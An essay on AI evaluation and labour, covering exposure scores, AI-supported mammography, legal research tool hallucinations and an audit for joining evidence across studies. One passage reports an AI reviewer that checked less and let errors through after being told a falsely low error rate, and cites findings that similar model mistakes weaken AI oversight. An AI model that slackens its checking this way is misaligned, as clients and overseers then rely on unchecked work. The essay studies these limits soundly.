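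Many jobs combine features of both models. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among essential tasks whose qualities multiply. Suppose there are two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day she spends on it. If she splits the day equally, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does the first task at a quality of 0.4, she can spend the whole day on the second, and the result rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The machine does the first task worse than she did, but her work on the second is now better and more valuable.

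The order of the tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows this with a model in which AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a chain. Suppose a job has six one-hour steps, AI can do three of them, and a person needs 20 minutes to check each unbroken run of AI steps. If the three AI steps are consecutive, the job takes 3 hours 20 minutes of human time. If they alternate with human steps, it takes four hours. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person does better, to keep a chain unbroken.

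### Exposure scores and actual use

Exposure scores rate how much of an occupation AI could affect. For the best-known ones, Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each O\*NET task takes, then calculated the share of each occupation's tasks that qualified. Imas reports their main result in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, which is that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. These scores are predictions and, unlike test scores, don't require anyone to run a system on the tasks.

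Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared such predictions with what workers say they do. They surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw the ten most important O\*NET tasks for their occupation, marked the ones they did, and then marked the ones they regularly used generative AI for.

By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Over the four rounds, at least a fifth of the workers in more than 80% of occupations used it, but in about 60% of occupations and 97% of tasks, fewer than half did.

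Felten and colleagues' exposure score, which compares the abilities an occupation needs with those AI has demonstrated, explained 53% of the variation in AI use between occupations. Three versions of Eloundou and colleagues' score explained 5%, 40% and 50%, with the versions that assume more capable AI explaining more. The same three versions explained 7% to 44% of the variation in use between tasks.

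Exposure scores are much worse at predicting whether a particular worker uses AI. Even a worker's exact occupation explains only about 18% of the variation between workers, and the scores explain 8% to 9%. The task a worker is doing explains about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it. This rises to 44% once the analysis also allows for some workers using AI more than others across all their tasks.

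Practice may be one reason for these differences. Among people who used AI at work, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. The longer-term users may have learned from experience or been keener from the start.

Some predictions were far off. Bick and colleagues' calculations from the exposure scores implied that 54% of receptionists would use AI, but only 8% did. For construction equipment operators, the prediction was 20% and the survey found 61%. Some of the largest gaps may be due to chance, since the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

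The survey also relies on people noticing that they are using AI. Using AI to help with a task is also different from handing the task over. Other researchers use records of conversations with chatbots. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined such records from Anthropic with estimates of what AI could do, and found that actual use was a fraction of what was feasible. Bick and colleagues object that such records rarely show the user's occupation. One analysis assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to editing documents, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that together employ 2.4% of workers.

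### Reading mammograms

Radiologists' work seemed easy to automate because scans are digital images and reading them involves fairly clear answers. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them at the same tasks within five or ten years. Last year he clarified that he had meant only image analysis.

There is now strong evidence from real patients for one kind of image analysis, the reading of mammograms (breast X-rays). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. An earlier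 analysis of the same trial by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted the readings.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

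Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The number of cancers found between screenings was 12% lower per woman, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial's main test was whether the AI group did no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result met that standard.

The groups were nearly equal in size, but the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer found between screenings. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would otherwise have appeared later or never caused symptoms. Finding such cancers raises the 80.5% figure even if it doesn't prevent a diagnosis between screenings.

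The trial measured cancers in actual patients instead of relying on a grader's verdict. Earlier software's trial results had not carried over to clinics. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, computer aids for mammography did well in trials in the 1990s, but when seven American clinics adopted them, doctors performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

The Swedish result may not apply everywhere. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Evidence from other countries is encouraging. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

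A study in South Korea also found more cancers with AI, but only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram there, so there was no second reading for AI to replace. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the results of the Swedish, Korean and other trials because they addressed different questions.

### The rest of a radiologist's job

Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, discussed results with other doctors, taught trainees and decided which scans to perform. Radiologists who work remotely probably spend more of their time reading images.

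If AI cut all that reading time by 44%, radiologists would save about 16% of their working time and could do about 19% more work. This estimate is generous, since most of the saving in Sweden came from dropping second readings, and many scans are read only once. Even if AI did all the reading and nobody checked it, output per hour would be only about 1.6 times as high (1/0.64).

Some tools also create work. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are false.

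*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's figure that the number of active American radiologists grew about 10% over ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026.

Official data are less precise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that 31,960 radiologists were employed in May 2023, with a standard error of 5.2%. The 95% confidence interval is about 28,700 to 35,200, so the survey could easily miss a 10% rise.

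Hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI, so rising employment doesn't show that AI has had no effect. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing. Faster reading can also increase demand. According to Mousa, radiologists read scans faster when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, but American doctors ordered so many more scans that hospitals laid off no radiologists.

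### Why occupations change less than scores suggest

AI may score well on an occupation's tasks but change the occupation little because it lacks some ability, the tests omit important tasks, people are slow to adopt it, or rules and liability limit its use. The radiology examples below come from Mousa, except Medicare's rule, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

| Reason | Example in radiology | Evidence that would point to it |
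|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital | The system fails on real cases even with the right tools and permission to act |
| Uncovered tasks | About 60% of AI models concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans | Records of working time reveal large tasks that no test includes |
| Slow adoption | A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used AI | Use keeps growing while the system and the rules stay the same |
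| Rules or liability | Medicare pays only if a licensed physician makes the final reading | Use jumps when a regulator, insurer or payer changes its terms |

Testing AI on a task that earlier tests left out shows whether it lacks the ability to do that task. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system fell short on more than half of the freelance projects even though no rule kept it from doing them, which suggests it lacked the ability, at least under the test's budget and conditions. By contrast, when two people do the same task under the same rules and only one uses AI, slow adoption is a likely reason for the difference, though they may also differ in how much help they need.

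Payment rules can make a tool widely used even when it doesn't help. In 2001, Medicare began paying radiologists $7 more per screening when they used the older mammography software. By 2010, they used it for about 74% of American mammograms, although large studies had found little benefit. High use is therefore weak evidence that a system does a task well. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes market research that found that payment still determines which imaging tools spread widely, and that hospitals buy AI to increase capacity, not to replace radiologists.

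The reasons can also overlap. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, partly because one defect could harm many patients. Better evidence of reliability might persuade them to change their terms, so an apparent legal obstacle may partly be a lack of ability. One exception is IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Its maker accepts liability for the software's mistakes if clinics follow the instructions. Comparing how much clinics use it with and without that protection would help show how much liability affects adoption.

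Bick and colleagues found that 18% of bank tellers used AI, against a prediction of 52%, and suggested that clerical workers may face privacy rules or lack technical skills. A bank could test these explanations by randomly choosing some branches where tellers may use an approved AI tool, and offering training at half of them. If permission alone greatly increased use, rules were probably the main obstacle. If use rose only with training, the problem was more likely slow adoption. If trained tellers tried the tool but gave up because they kept having to correct it, the tool probably wasn't capable enough. The bank should also record how tellers spend their day, since AI might handle every task in the exposure score and tellers would still have to serve customers who want cash.

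## Can separately supported steps be joined into one argument?

Few studies follow an AI system from a test score all the way to finished work in an office, so people usually combine several. One study might show that a model answers legal questions well, and another that lawyers catch most of the errors in AI drafts. Together they seem to show that a law firm can rely on the model if its lawyers check the drafts. Reynolds points out that both studies can be sound and still not support that conclusion. In symbols,

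Warr(*C*₁) and Warr(*C*₂) do not imply Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁).

Warr(*C*) means that the evidence for an inference *C* is good enough for its intended use. *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ is the longer inference formed by *C*₁ followed by *C*₂.

### Five things that have to match

Two inferences can be joined only if the conclusion of the first is the starting point of the second. Reynolds checks this by comparing five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Here are those fields for a firm that wants to use a model's score on a legal benchmark as evidence about its own work.

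| Field | Benchmark | Firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A language model | The model with a legal database, a drafting template and a lawyer's review |
| Population | Questions written to the benchmark's rules | Research requests about the firm's clients |
| Conditions | The question comes with all the necessary text | The system has to search for the law |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Defects in the finished memo |
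| Period | The day of the test | The next six months |

Both columns are about "legal tasks", but they differ in every row. The firm can still use the score if someone shows that a difference is harmless or measures its effect. An unchanged product name isn't enough to show that the model is the same, since the vendor may have replaced it.

Reynolds invents an example of a chain that fails this way. A model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with the relevant text. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from an application that searches a database. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 89% of the final memos will be sound. But suppose the application misses a controlling case (a decision the court must follow) on 20% of requests, and the lawyers' instructions don't tell them to search for missing cases. Then at least a fifth of the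 memos are defective, even though both studies were right. The benchmark supplied the text, so it didn't test searching, and the review study counted only citations that appeared in the drafts.

### Tools sold as "hallucination-free"

Commercial legal research tools are a similar case. Vendors argued that their tools would avoid hallucinations, or false statements, because they drew on databases of real law. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found no published evidence for such claims and tested three of the tools in spring 2024. They registered their 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't select the ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

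Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, did worse than all three tools, so searching a database did help.

LexisNexis's claim was true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. But when the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who doesn't exist, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. In another answer, it treated a ruling as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. A lawyer who checks only that the cited case exists would miss both errors. The vendor had evidence about whether its citations were real, but customers needed evidence about whether those citations supported the answers.

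Reynolds also treats the tools' incomplete answers, which made up more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's responses, as examples of omitted authority. This seems questionable because the category consists of refusals and answers without proper citations, which a lawyer can recognize immediately. It is much harder to notice when an answer cites three real cases but omits the controlling one.

The vendors' objections to the study also concerned mismatched fields. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters said Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for researching primary law and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The researchers then got access to AI-Assisted Research, and it hallucinated more often than Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis told reporters that its own data suggested a much lower rate than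 the study found for its tool, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. Both rates could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions and don't claim to measure the rate in everyday use. Their results refute the claim that the tools never hallucinate, but a firm can't use those results to predict how often its own lawyers will get a false answer.

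The date of a study also matters. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study by Magesh and colleagues outdated and says that tools are now much better. A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), gave 200 research questions to three legal AI products and ChatGPT. The four products scored 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. Magesh and colleagues had tested none of these products, so the two studies don't show how much any one tool improved. Vendors could also withdraw from *VLAIR* before publication, which may have removed some low scores.

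Errors can still get past lawyers. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* describes an April 2026 decision in which an American court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters tool. One brief doesn't show how often this happens.

### When everything matches and the prediction still fails

Suppose one study finds that systems with higher test scores write fewer defective drafts, and another measures how many defects lawyers remove from the same systems' drafts on the same requests. All five fields now match. Let *B* be a system's test result, *D* whether its draft is defective and *Z* whether the memo is still defective after review. The rules of probability let us split the final result by the quality of the draft:

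P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z*, *D* = *d* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) P(*D* = *d* | *B*).

The study of drafts provides P(*D* | *B*). The study of review provides P(*Z* | *D*), the chance that a defect survives review, averaged over all the systems. But the equation requires P(*Z* | *D*, *B*), the chance that a defect survives when the draft comes from a system with a particular score. We can use the average in its place if *Z* is independent of *B* given *D*, meaning that once we know whether a draft is defective, the system's score doesn't help predict whether the final memo will be defective.

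The joined argument fails if stronger systems make errors that are harder to catch. In an invented example, two systems each write 100 drafts, and lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%.

| System | Defective drafts | Caught in review | Predicted to remain | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Lower score | 40 | 39 | 4 | 1 |

40% of the stronger system's defects survive, compared with only 2.5% of the weaker one's, perhaps because the stronger system omits cases while the weaker one makes them up. The prediction assumes 10% for both, so a firm that relied on it would choose the system that leaves four times as many defects in its memos.

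Some evidence suggests this could happen. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Lawyers might do better than AI reviewers, but they too can check a citation on the page more easily than they can notice a missing one.

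A good score can also lead reviewers to check less. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed 40 AI-written drafts. When the researchers told it that the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%, it made about seven fewer checks per draft. Errors got past it in 22.5% of cases, compared with none when it knew the true rate. If lawyers respond to a high benchmark score in the same way, the score affects how many defects remain after review.

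The choice of tool can affect finished work as well as drafts. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of two tools on legal tasks. Using o1-preview deepened people's analysis, while using Vincent AI did not add hallucinations to their work.

The effect of review depends on the kind of error, so in transportability terms error type is an effect modifier. Reynolds's first additional requirement is that such modifiers stay in the analysis wherever two studies are joined. The researchers could report separate catch rates for omitted and invented citations, then weight them by how often each system makes each kind of error. They can do this without new experiments if the original records list the two kinds separately.

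The second requirement is to carry forward any uncertainty and shared data. Suppose 10% of a system's drafts are defective, with a plausible range of 6% to 14%, and lawyers catch 90% of them, with a range of 80% to 95%. The best estimate is that 1% of final memos are defective, but the figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.8%. Passing on only the 1% makes the result look much more precise than it is.

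Two results based on the same data can look like independent support when they aren't. If a developer refined both the drafting prompt and the review instructions on the same 50 requests, both will probably look better than they would on new requests. Using one AI model to review another's drafts carries a similar risk. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so the reviewer may miss the drafter's mistakes.

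### A law firm tests its own application

Reynolds shows how a firm could collect the missing evidence itself. The firm and all its results are invented. It practises employment law in Ontario and wants an AI application to draft one-page memos on two kinds of question: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. A lawyer will review every memo line by line.

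The firm develops its prompts and scoring rules on older files. It then fixes the version of every component and tests the application on 200 later requests of each kind, each from a different client's file. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers independently list the controlling authorities for each request, so the standard doesn't depend on what the application finds. A memo is defective if a cited source can't be found, if a cited passage doesn't support the point, or if an authority on the list is missing. Scorers who don't know how the memos were produced assess each memo before and after review.

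The application also drafts a second memo for each request, after the firm puts similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the search results. A different lawyer reviews the second memo.

The firm decides in advance to tolerate defects in up to 3% of final memos. It considers a use supported if the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3%, and defeated if the lower bound is above 3%. Any citation that leads nowhere and survives review also defeats the use. Otherwise, the use is unresolved.

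| Requests (200 each) | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 | 1 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice | 52 | 18 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

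The 2.35% is the defect rate *p* at which the firm would have only a 5% chance of seeing one defect or none:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ + 200*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁹ = 0.05.

One more defect raises the bound to 3.11%. The application may well be good enough in that condition, but 200 requests aren't enough to show it. With eight more requests and no further defects, the bound would have fallen below 3%. But the firm can't keep adding requests until the application passes, because that would make it more likely to pass by chance. The firm would have to plan a larger test or collect a new sample.

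The drafts had similar defect rates, 19% for termination memos and 26% for notice memos. Review accounted for most of the final difference, reducing the number of defective memos from 38 to 1 for termination clauses but only from 52 to 18 for notice periods. Pooling the two gives a final defect rate of 4.75%, but the separate rates were 0.5% for termination memos and 9% for notice memos.

None of the 200 termination memos kept a citation that could not be traced to a source, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The firm also has to decide whether the time saved is worth the remaining defects and the lawyers' reviewing time. It chose the 3% tolerance itself, and another firm could reasonably set a stricter one. Before relying on the memos, the firm could run the application alongside ordinary work for a while without sending the results to anyone.

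### Replacing the benchmark instead of confirming it

The firm's good result on termination clauses doesn't confirm the developer's benchmark. The firm tested only one application, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests and can't explain why some memos were defective and others weren't. Testing whether scores predict defects would require running many different systems on the same requests.

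Reynolds calls the relation between the two studies "replacement". The firm's evidence for using the application on termination clauses would be just as good if nobody had run the benchmark. The benchmark may still have helped the firm decide which applications to try. Two studies can also converge, meaning that they independently support the same claim.

Replacement is often the best outcome for a firm with one decision to make, but the local result covers only the version, kind of request and review procedure that the firm tested. If the vendor changes the model or the database, the firm has to repeat the parts of the test that the change affects. It can usually keep the requests, lists of authorities and scoring rules.

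### What developers would have to publish

Other researchers can build on a benchmark result only if the developer reports it in enough detail. If a developer adds irrelevant text to a test's questions and the average score stays the same, the score on every question may be unchanged, or half the scores may have risen and half fallen. Reynolds cites data from Zhang and colleagues, who added such text in 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The average score typically moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by almost seven.

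An average can also hide errors that matter only near a pass mark. One of the AI graders that Lyu and Thompson tested scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average, on a nine-point scale, but overstated the share of acceptable answers by 17.3 percentage points.

The law firm would want to know whether the model failed mostly on questions about recent law. To find out, it needs the model's answer and score for each question, along with the prompts, the tools the model could use, the grader's decisions and the exact model version. It also needs to know which questions came from the same template, because twenty variations on one question provide less evidence than twenty unrelated ones. Publishing all this could leak the test into training data, so a developer might give an independent auditor access instead.

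The developer can't supply the rest of the evidence, because only the firm can see its own requests and how its lawyers review drafts. The developer therefore has no basis for promising that the final memos will be sound.

### Does this add anything to Kane?

A complete argument of the kind Kane asks for would already include the assumptions that connect one study to the next. Reynolds accepts this and doesn't claim to have found a gap in Kane's theory. The audit is meant for arguments that people assemble afterwards from studies by different organisations, when perhaps nobody has written those assumptions down. Someone has to check that the steps connect before applying the saying Kane repeats, that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

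This contribution is modest but useful because comparing five fields is quick and would have exposed the problem with "hallucination-free" citations. The comparison helps less with errors like those in the example of the two systems, because nobody will look for such errors until someone suspects that reviewers miss them. A careless firm could also fill in every field and still use a poor list of authorities. Reynolds acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether evaluators who use the audit make better decisions.

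### What a small firm can afford

The full audit takes a lot of time. If listing the authorities for one request takes an hour, two lawyers who each cover all 400 requests would spend 800 hours on the lists alone, and would then have 800 drafts to review. Even a good application may not pass. If its true defect rate were 1%, a third of what the firm tolerates, it would have only about a 40% chance of producing at most one defect in 200 requests.

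A small firm could try 30 closed files instead. If it found no defects, the upper bound on the defect rate would still be 9.5%, and it would need 99 requests without a defect to get below 3%. Thirty files are enough to reveal an application that fails often, and may be enough for a tool that only suggests where to search. Reynolds recommends that such firms also run a trial alongside ordinary work, keep a log of errors and authorise only a narrow use.

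Magesh and colleagues worry that only rich firms will be able to evaluate legal AI tools. Their example is Paul Weiss, a firm with more than $2 billion in annual revenue, which tested a tool called Harvey and published no figures. They want professional organisations and independent third parties to lead the testing. Small firms could also pool their files, provided they all use the same version of the application with the same database. Each firm would still have to check how many errors its own lawyers catch.
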